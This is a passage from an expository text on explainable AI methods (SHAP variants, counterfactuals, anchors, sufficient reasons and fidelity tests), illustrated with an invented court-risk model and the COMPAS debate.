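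*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP with a two-feature example, adapted here to court records. Suppose a model's score is 1 for anyone who has missed a court date and 0 for everyone else, and half of all defendants have missed one. The file also records whether a court issued a warrant, which happens exactly when someone misses a date, but the model ignores this entry. A person with both entries scores 0.5 above the average. Interventional SHAP attributes all of that to the missed date. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.25 to each entry, because either one is enough to predict the score.

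Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is right because a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value while leaving the others alone. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones only as an approximation that was easier to calculate, but Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the better definition.

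Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argued for conditional values in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warned that treating features as independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model, and developed better estimates of the conditional values. But they counted an explanation as wrong if it was far from the conditional values. For a linear model, interventional SHAP gives each feature its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average, and it is hard to see how that misrepresents what the model computed.

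Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they ran an experiment to support each option. In the first, they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, because a feature's interventional contribution in a linear model is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average.

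Their second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response that depended on those 40, and trained a model to predict it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because the model tended to use one gene from a correlated group, and conditional SHAP also gave credit to the others. That helps a biologist looking for genes to test, but a refused applicant wants to know which features the lender's model used.

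Giving credit to unused features also matters when checking a model for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit. They suggest this could help reveal a model that relies on a banned characteristic through correlated features. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a characteristic it never received. Conditional values cannot distinguish these two situations, so the auditor also has to check the list of inputs.

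Both versions have drawbacks when features are correlated. Interventional SHAP can combine values that never occur together, such as an age of 19 and a first arrest thirty years ago. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates how this forces a model to extrapolate to cases with little or no training data. The feature contributions calculated for a defendant therefore depend partly on the model's scores for combinations that cannot occur.

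Conditional SHAP avoids impossible people but requires an estimate of how the features vary together, for every subset that it fixes. The more features it fixes, the fewer people in the data match, and soon there are too few for a good estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, fixing any one feature leaves only that person. All features then get equal contributions, whatever the model does. Analysts can treat nearby values as equal, but the results then depend on how close the values must be. Duplicate features also change the contributions. If the court file had a third entry that always matched the missed date, each entry's share would drop from 0.25 to about 0.17. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could differ for this reason alone.

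The interventional version seems better for explaining a decision to the person affected. A conditional value could put a factor the model never used on a lender's list of reasons, which would breach the accuracy rule in Regulation B's commentary. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, are interventional by default. Users still have to choose the population that supplies the feature values, and that choice also changes the contributions.

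### Calculating the values

An exact calculation needs the average score for every subset of the features. That means eight averages for the invented model, 512 for a model with nine features and more than 17 billion for one with 34. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features.

For tree models, TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks how all the subsets would divide at each branch, rather than running the model once per subset. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, so exact values are feasible even for large collections of trees. TreeSHAP can process the trees separately and sum the results because average scores add up. Checking whether a few features fix the output of such a collection is much harder, because what is guaranteed about each tree's output separately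 does not determine the total.

For other models, the usual solution is sampling. One method draws random orders of the features and averages the changes, as in Sam's table but without listing every order. It needs four times as many orders to halve the typical error. Another method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but with different weights. Subsets that fix almost none or almost all of the features get the most weight, and the fit has to match the average score and the person's own score exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit uses every subset. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews these methods, along with faster ones for particular kinds of model.

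Neural networks can also be explained with gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each feature increases slightly. A plain gradient is quick to calculate, but it can be near zero for an important feature if the score has levelled off. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the case. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a chosen baseline case to the real one, so that the contributions sum to the difference between the two scores. If the invented model accepted fractions, and the baseline were a defendant over 25 with a clean record, Sam's missed date and age would get 0.2 each. If the baseline defendant had also missed a court date, age would get the whole 0.4. Sundararajan and Najmi note that Integrated Gradients does not work for collections of trees, because their scores change in jumps.

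Günther and colleagues count LIME as a variant of gradients, since it also measures how the score changes near the case. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that SHAP values, by contrast, do not depend on how the model behaves near the case. SHAP is local only in that it explains one person's score, and it does so by comparing that person with everyone, however different they are.

### Models for which the contributions are exact

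SHAP's numbers are exactly what each feature added if the model is additive, meaning that its score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature. The terms can be straight lines, curves or steps, but no term may depend on two features at once. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers each term, measured from its average, even when the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP is guaranteed to do so only when the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg also trained an additive model on a travel dataset and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. The values lay almost exactly on the model's own curves.

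A lender's points scorecard is an additive model. For the applicant refused with 120 points, SHAP's contributions would be the points lost on each feature relative to the average for all applicants. On a scorecard, SHAP therefore gives the same explanation as the method lenders already used.

With other models, the contributions are averages that include each feature's share of the interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg measured how much interaction various classifiers contain and found a great deal in the nearest-neighbour classifier, which bases its decision on the outcomes of the most similar past cases. SHAP values describe such a classifier poorly, but its decisions are still easy to explain by showing the person the past cases that determined them.

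## Differences and guarantees: what would have changed the decision, and what was enough for it

SHAP gives Sam's missed court date a contribution of 0.15, but that number doesn't show whether the model would still have flagged Sam without the missed date. A counterfactual explanation does, because it states a change in the features that would have changed the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of features that was enough for the decision whatever values the other features had. Both depend on which side of the threshold the score falls, rather than on how far it moves.

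### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000 if all other features had stayed the same. The applicant learns which fact the decision depended on but not how the model works, so a lender can give this explanation without disclosing the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested something similar in CK's case.

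Many different changes would reverse most decisions, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Let *x* be the person's features, *x*′ an altered version of them, *f* the model's score and *y*′ the score the person needed. The program looks for the *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the needed score, and *d* is the distance between the altered features and the real ones. The program solves this, increases *λ* to give the penalty more weight, and repeats until the altered case scores close enough to *y*′. Developers fit neural networks with the same kind of search, but they keep the features fixed and vary the network's numbers. The search can settle on an altered case that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results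 can serve as alternative explanations.

Sam's case needs no search. Sam would have avoided the flag by not missing the court date or by being 25 or over, since either change alone lowers the score to 0.2. These two counterfactuals are equally short, but only the first was within Sam's control. A program that returns only one might pick age, and Sam would then conclude that going to court would have made no difference.

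### What counts as a small change

The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*)| / MAD(*k*)

where the sum covers every feature *k*. MAD(*k*) is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce changes to one or two features, while adding up squared differences favours small changes to all of them.

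They tested this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each student, the program looked for the smallest change that would give an average prediction. These were its answers for one black student:

| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Student's actual record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
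| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Every row uses the same student and network. The plain squared measure gives a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. This happens because grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a large change in grades counts as small.

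The data records race as 0 or 1, but the unrestricted search gave this student a value of −0.3. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with each permitted value and kept the closer result.

A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not rule out that dependence. The explanations for white students changed only their exam scores, although the same network produced their predictions. A lender therefore could not clear its model of discrimination by pointing out that an applicant's counterfactual did not change race.

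The MAD formula also fails for a yes/no feature on which most people have the same value. If 80% of defendants have no pending charge, the MAD is zero, and the program cannot divide by it. The developer has to choose a weight for such features, and that choice affects which explanation people get.

### Changes that are possible and within the person's power

The altered case must also be possible. In image recognition, the same kind of search finds barely visible changes that make a network label a picture as something else. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these altered pictures lie slightly outside the range of real images. They conclude that whether a counterfactual is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original case.

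For tabular data, a simple precaution is to keep each feature within its observed range. Wachter and colleagues did this with a model that predicted diabetes from eight features. This precaution still allows impossible combinations, such as a 22-year-old with fifteen years in the same job, because their method treats the features as independent. They defend treating them this way for people who want to check their records for mistakes, since a clerk can mistype an income without changing anything else in the record. The defence is weaker for advice about the future, because someone who changes jobs to earn more also loses their years in the old job, which a lender's model may count.

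A developer can also rule out changes the person cannot make. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that people must be able to act on advice about getting a different decision in future, and that the advice must be diverse enough to suit people with different amounts of time and money. But if the program is not allowed to change age, Sam would learn only about the missed date, and a lawyer who wanted to challenge the use of age would not learn that it had affected the decision. Giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, avoids this if the list includes some changes Sam cannot make.

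### Rules that almost guarantee the decision

A counterfactual describes one altered version of a case and guarantees nothing about other versions. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had introduced LIME two years earlier, proposed a method that looks for a rule covering many cases. An anchor is a rule that the person's case satisfies and under which the model almost always gives the same output as it gave for that case. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get this output, and its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule.

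| Rule for Sam's flag | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| Missed court date | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Missed court date, no pending charge | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Missed court date, under 25 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Missed court date, under 25, no pending charge | 1 | 1/8 |

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95, which only the last two rules reach. Their program picks the one of the two with more coverage, so Sam's anchor is "missed court date, under 25".

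To find an anchor in a larger model, the program starts with no conditions and adds one at a time. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by generating altered cases that satisfy the rule and running the model on them. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step, since the best single condition may not belong to the best pair. With the settings in the paper, the program accepts a rule once it is 95% confident that the precision is high enough. An accepted rule may therefore have exceptions in up to 5% of cases, or in more if the estimate is wrong.

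One experiment used 400 boosted trees that predicted whether people released from prison would be rearrested. An anchor for one prediction of rearrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using this model for bail would be unfair, because race and gender were so prominent in its anchors. They also simulated a reader who used each explanation to predict the model's output for other people. With anchors, the reader was right 94.8% of the time but could predict the output for only 4.8% of people on average. A reader who applied LIME's formulas to everyone was right 71.7% of the time.

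Anchors get longer when a case is close to the threshold. Another model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine of his twelve features, including his country, race, occupation and marital status. A rule that long mostly shows that nearly any change would have reversed the prediction.

Precision also depends on the population. If 96% of defendants with a missed court date were under 25, "missed court date" alone would have a precision of 0.96 and pass as an anchor. The model would be the same, and it would still not flag a 30-year-old who had missed a date.

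### Reasons that hold without exception

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines an abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, as a set of features that, fixed at the person's values, guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. The guarantee is proved from the model rather than estimated from samples, so it does not depend on how common each kind of case is.

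A program can find a set with no unneeded features that guarantees the decision by starting with all the features and trying to release each in turn. For Sam, releasing the pending charge leaves scores of 0.6 and 0.8, both above the threshold of 0.45, so the program drops it. Releasing the missed date as well would allow a score of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the program keeps it. It keeps age for the same reason. The missed date and age together are the only such set for Sam, because every set that guarantees the flag has to contain both.

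Marques-Silva and Huang pair this with the contrastive explanation, a set of features that could change the output if they were free to vary, again with no unnecessary features. Sam's case has two, the missed date alone and age alone, which are the features changed in Sam's two counterfactuals.

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations determine each other. If a set of fixed features included none of the features in some contrastive explanation, those features could all vary, and the output could change. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. The smallest sets that meet this condition are exactly the sufficient reasons, and the same is true with the two kinds of explanation swapped. Sam's reason must include both the missed date and age, because each is a contrastive explanation on its own.

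The pattern reverses for a 30-year-old who has never missed a court date. Either the person's age or the clean court record is enough on its own to guarantee no flag. This case therefore has two sufficient reasons, each with one feature, and one contrastive explanation with both features. Which sufficient reason the program returns depends on which feature it tries to release first. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* that a case can have several sufficient reasons, each emphasising different facts about it.

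A feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason. The pending charge appears in none of Sam's sufficient reasons, so it is irrelevant to the flag. SHAP, which divides up the score, still gave the absence of a pending charge a contribution of −0.10.

### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

Létoffé and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than confusing the score with the decision. Their example is a tree with three features. Features 1 and 2 can each be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and all twelve combinations are equally common. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 0 in four of the six combinations, 4 in one and 7 in the other. The 4 and the 7 occur only when feature 3 is 0 or 1.

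The case to explain has the values 1, 1 and 2, and its output is 1. Feature 1 is the only sufficient reason, because it fixes the output by itself. Changing it is also the only way to change the output. But SHAP gives it this calculation:

| Already fixed | Average output | After also fixing feature 1 | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| Feature 2 | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
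| Feature 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each change by its share of the orders and adding the results gives −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0. Feature 2 gets 0.083 and feature 3 gets −0.5, although neither can affect the output while feature 1 is 1. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a four-feature tree with the same structure as Sam's case, where two features together form the only sufficient reason. SHAP gives those two features zero and the other two nonzero values.

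These SHAP values correctly answer a question about averages. Learning only that feature 1 is 1 lowers the expected output, because it rules out outputs of 4 and 7. Learning it after feature 3 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The effects happen to cancel out. But a person who wants to know why the output was 1 is unlikely to be asking about averages, and a list of main factors based on these values would leave out feature 1, the only feature that mattered.

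Part of the problem comes from the choice of which output to average. An analyst could run SHAP on whether the output is 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Feature 1 would then get 0.5, the whole difference from the average, and the other features would get zero. The same approach works for Sam, where running SHAP on the flag instead of the score gives 0.375 each to the missed date and age, and zero to the pending charge.

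SHAP values do not always show which features were enough for a decision, however. For a 30-year-old with a missed court date, age alone guarantees that there will be no flag, but running SHAP on the flag still gives the missed date a value of +0.125. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes/no models with any number of features, an irrelevant feature can get a higher value than a relevant one.

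### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule for dividing a total among features but change the value given to each set of features. A set is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Under these corrected scores, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the three-feature tree, feature 1 gets 1 and the others get 0. For Sam, the missed date and age get 0.5 each, and the pending charge gets 0.

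The corrected scores still leave out how the features combine. The 30-year-old who has never missed a court date gets the same scores as Sam, 0.5 for age and 0.5 for the court record. The sufficient reasons show the difference between them, which is that it took both features to flag Sam, while either one was enough to keep the 30-year-old from being flagged.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets. They measured how closely the rankings agreed on the top five features, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises to 0 for a neural network that read handwritten digits. The choice of method therefore matters in practice, though we cannot tell from low agreement alone which ranking is better. For complex models, their program checks only a sample of cases and counts a set of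 features as sufficient if it finds no exception, which is a much weaker guarantee than a proof.

### How large a model the exact methods can handle

For some models, sufficient reasons are easy to find. On a points scorecard, a set of features guarantees a refusal if the applicant would still miss the pass mark with full points on everything else, which takes one sum to check. Sufficient reasons are also easy to find for a single decision tree, but not for large collections of trees. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME* that the problem is also computationally hard for neural networks.

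With a neural network, the program has to prove at each step that no combination of values for the released features could change the output. Gomes and colleagues check the features' whole range by writing the network as linear constraints and having a solver search for a combination that changes the output. The program first calculates rough limits on each unit's output and calls the solver only if those limits are not enough to decide, which cut the time for an explanation by up to 89.26%. The method covers networks that pass numbers straight from layer to layer, so it does not directly apply to a tabular foundation model like TabPFN-3, which also compares each new row with past cases.

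Much of the work on larger networks gives a weaker guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) guarantees the output only if the features allowed to vary stay close to their original values. That makes sense for the brightness of a pixel but not for a pending charge, which a person either has or does not have. The paper's program merges units that behave alike to form a smaller network. Any set of features sufficient for this smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the program cannot tell from the smaller network whether a set is sufficient, it splits some of the merged units again.

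Even so, an explanation took about two minutes on average for a handwritten digit, 20 minutes for a small photograph and nearly three hours for a traffic sign. The explanations were also long: when the researchers stopped the program after 100 seconds, its explanation of a digit still contained about 204 of the 784 pixels on average. The anchors program took around a second or less per image, but its rules were truly sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs.

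Boumazouza and colleagues gain speed by using limits on the network's output that are certain to hold but may be too wide. Their program can release many features at once, which would normally be unsafe. For the 30-year-old with a clean court record, for example, releasing either age or the court record leaves the decision fixed, but releasing both does not. The program avoids this by adding up the largest effect each released feature could have. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on small photographs, a case where exact methods had become impractical. The features it keeps are certain to be sufficient for changes within the chosen range, but some may be unnecessary because the limits are loose.

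## Fidelity: whether the explanation matches the model

If a program has proved a sufficient reason from the model, that reason is true of the model. Lists of main factors, LIME formulas and SHAP values come without such a proof, so someone has to check their fidelity (also called faithfulness), which is how closely they match what the model computes. Fidelity is easy to confuse with three other properties.

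Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. Most people would expect a prediction of reoffending to depend on prior crimes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses that expectation to test explanations. The researchers took boosted trees trained on COMPAS data, removed the most important feature, the number of prior crimes, and retrained the model. A language model that explains the new model's predictions is still inclined to mention prior crimes. A judge would probably accept that explanation even though it would be false.

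Fidelity is also separate from the model's accuracy. HART's forecasts were often wrong, but an explanation could still have correctly described how HART reached a wrong forecast. Some tests mix the two. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) removes a highly ranked feature and measures how much worse the predictions become, which depends on how well that feature predicts real outcomes as well as on how the model uses it.

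Finally, an explanation is stable if it barely changes when the case barely changes. Stability doesn't guarantee fidelity, since sending every defendant the same list of factors would be perfectly stable. Fidelity can also require an abrupt change. In the invented model, a missed court date adds 0.4 to Sam's score until Sam's 25th birthday and nothing afterwards, so a faithful explanation has to change on that day.

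### Agreement on decisions and R-squared on scores

If the explanation is a surrogate, the obvious check is to run it and the model on the same cases. When all eight versions of Sam's record count equally, LIME's formula is 0.1 + 0.2*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.2*c*. With the same threshold of 0.45, it compares with the model like this:

| Missed court date (*a*) | Under 25 (*b*) | Pending charge (*c*) | Model | Surrogate |
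|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, no flag | 0.1, no flag |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4, no flag | 0.3, no flag |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2, no flag | 0.3, no flag |
| **0** | **1** | **1** | **0.4, no flag** | **0.5, flag** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2, no flag | 0.3, no flag |
| **1** | **0** | **1** | **0.4, no flag** | **0.5, flag** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6, flag (Sam) | 0.5, flag (Sam) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8, flag | 0.7, flag |

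The surrogate agrees with the model in six of the eight cases, or 75%. It wrongly flags people who have a pending charge and only one of the other two features. A surrogate that never flagged anyone would also reach 75%, because the model flags only two of the eight cases.

R-squared measures how well the surrogate matches the model's scores. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of those scores. Every error here is 0.1, so the average squared error is 0.01. The variance is 0.04, so R-squared is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. A perfect match would get 1, and a surrogate that always gave the average score of 0.4 would get 0.

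A surrogate can do perfectly on one measure and very badly on the other. A rule that gives a score of 1 to anyone under 25 who has missed a court date and 0 to everyone else agrees with all eight decisions, but its R-squared is −1.5, much worse than always giving the average score. Agreement is more relevant for Sam, who wants to know about the flag. A judge who sees the score also needs the surrogate to get the scores right.

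### Deletion tests

A ranking of features doesn't produce a score, so it needs a different kind of check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two. One removes the features the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes, as it should if they mattered. The other keeps only those features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A related metric in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) runs from −1 to 1 and is high if changing the supposedly important features affects the prediction.

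With court records, removing a feature usually means giving it another value. Changing Sam's missed court date to a clean record removes the flag, so the test correctly shows that the missed date mattered. But testing one feature at a time fails for the 30-year-old who has never missed a court date. Their age and clean record are each enough to prevent a flag, so changing either one alone has no effect, and the test would wrongly show that neither of the only two features that mattered made a difference.

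Deletion tests that remove the top few features also ignore the size of the contributions. An explanation could put the missed date's contribution at 0.15 or 0.4 and get the same score, as long as the order of the features didn't change. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found that methods with similar rankings generally got similar fidelity scores, and cautions that these scores measure "predictive utility rather than exact content".

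Scores for the same method also vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation, on which random explanations score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality. So someone who reads that SHAP or LIME is "faithful" still knows little about how faithful it is for a particular lender's model.

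### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the model either.

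The argument applies to surrogates like the one in the table, because Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour. But Sam is asking about one decision, and an explanation of it might only have to be right about that decision.

This reply does refute the claim that explanations must be wrong, because an explanation can be incomplete without being inaccurate. For a 30-year-old who has missed a court date, "being 25 or over was enough to prevent a flag" is exactly true of the invented model, even though it leaves out what happens to people under 25.

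LIME follows the same idea less strictly, since its formula only has to be close to the model near one case. The formula weighted towards Sam is −0.025 + 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*. Its R-squared is 0.88 with those weights, but 0.61 if everyone counts equally. The weighting improves the fit for people like Sam at the expense of people unlike Sam. The formula gives the same decision as the model for Sam and for everyone who differs from Sam in just one feature, which covers most of what Sam would want to know.

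Matching the output is not enough to make an explanation "right about that decision". Sam's SHAP values of +0.15, +0.15 and −0.10 add up to the required 0.2, but so do 0, 0 and +0.2, which credit everything to the pending charge that Sam doesn't have. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that a test using only the totals cannot distinguish real SHAP values from fabricated ones.

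For the defendant who is like Sam but has a pending charge, LIME's formula, weighted towards this person in the same way, gives 0.775, close to the model's 0.8, and both flag the defendant. Without the missed date, the formula gives 0.475 and still flags the same person, while the model gives 0.4 and does not. The formula makes the same mistake about age, so it implies that no single change would have helped, when either of these two would have. A narrower width would fix this, but only someone who can run the model would know to choose one.

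An explanation of one case also has to be right about some altered versions of that case. Anyone who can run the model can check the versions that matter. With 34 yes/no features, checking the effect of changing each one separately takes 34 runs. The lender or the software company can easily do that, but Sam cannot. Rudin's worry about not knowing which explanations are wrong is justified for Sam because nobody has checked Sam's explanation, although it could be checked.

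Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, also needs more support. A court doesn't need explanations to measure how often a model's forecasts are correct, but it can't learn from that measurement whether the model relied on something wrong or irrelevant in Sam's case.

### COMPAS, race and the wrong features

An explanation can agree with the model in every real case and still name the wrong features. If the court file has a warrant entry exactly when it has a missed court date, a surrogate that uses warrants could match a model that uses missed dates on every real defendant, but the explanation would be false. Finding the error would require running the model on a record that never occurs, such as one with a missed date and no warrant.

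Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which do not use race explicitly but do use age and criminal history. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a surrogate could predict such a model's output fairly well with a rule like "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Rudin suggests calling such findings "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and argues that the news organisation ProPublica mistakenly treated one as an explanation in its investigation of COMPAS.

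ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability. The regression predicted whether COMPAS had rated each of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, as medium or high risk rather than low. The inputs were race, sex, three age bands, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

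The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.6. The regression predicts an 18% chance of a higher rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 who had no priors, was charged with a felony and did not reoffend. It predicts a 26% chance for a black man with the same record, which is 45% higher, the figure that ProPublica reported.

Rudin says that ProPublica built a linear explanation of COMPAS that depended on race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. This is partly unfair, because ProPublica described the regression as a test for racial disparities and didn't intend it as a copy of COMPAS. It was poorly designed for copying COMPAS, since it included later reoffending, information that wasn't available when COMPAS scored people. Rudin's criticism is stronger on age, because the regression's result still depends on whether ProPublica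 adjusted for age properly.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. The company's guide gives a formula in which each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If that were correct, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line. Instead they formed a curve, with the general score falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year until about 50, and 0.021 a year after that. A regression that groups age into three bands fits this curve badly, especially for young people, and could attribute some of the effect of age to race because the two are correlated in the data.

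The company, Northpointe, replied that its guide had described the score informally and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this reply as a sign that the company may indeed have transformed age. They ask how anyone reading the equation printed in the guide was supposed to know that.

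They had also subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the error by only 2 to 3% in each of eight comparisons. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion has the same weakness as ProPublica's. None of the models predicted the rest of the score well, and Rudin and colleagues had no data on answers to the questions about work, education or drug use. One question is how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. COMPAS could rely heavily on answers like that, which may be correlated with race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify their hypotheses without access to the model. Their analysis shows that ProPublica's regression did not establish that COMPAS depends on race, but it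 does not rule out that dependence.

ProPublica's best-known finding, which doesn't depend on the regression, is that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that this showed racial bias. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model based only on age was equally unfair by ProPublica's definition, so such a gap can arise without race as an input.

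The dispute over COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. According to Rudin, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Anyone could then check whether race was among its inputs. Even if a model is complex, a researcher with access can change one feature and run the model again. Nobody outside the company could make either check on COMPAS.

### Rebuilding the model's scores from the explanation

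Selbæk and Hammer test whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce the model. For each new case, they add up the effects that the explanation gives to the feature values and compare the total with the model's score. They fit only the overall level, because a fitted formula could make up for a poor explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer compared SHAP and LIME with two global methods that draw a curve for each feature. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows what the average score would be if everyone had a given value of the feature. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the changes in score over many small steps in the feature, using only people whose real values are near each step. SHAP and LIME produce numbers for individuals, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged the numbers of people with similar feature values to draw comparable curves.

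The tests covered 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic ones and four kinds of complex model. These are the average R-squared values on the real datasets:

| Method | Effects added up as they are | After refitting the weight of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Refitting removes much of LIME's deficit in fidelity. Its default settings shrink the coefficients, so its curves often have about the right shape but are too flat. A lender who only ranks features might not notice the shrinkage, but a judge who takes the coefficients literally would underestimate the features' effects.

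The ranking depends on whether the features are correlated. When they are independent, Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of the PDP curves is the best possible additive summary of the model. SHAP was slightly worse than PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by an average of 0.005. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13, by an average of 0.096.

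PDP loses its advantage because it changes one feature while leaving the others alone, even if the resulting combination almost never occurs. In a synthetic test with a correlation of 0.85 between features, PDP reproduced the two tree-based models well, with R-squared values of 0.885 and 0.905, but reproduced a neural network much less well, with a value of 0.541. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it directly, that the predictions of tree models stay within the range they learned, while a network can give extreme scores to unusual combinations.

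The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP made almost no difference here, although it can matter a lot for one person's explanation. For tree models, the two versions were within 0.001 of each other on average.

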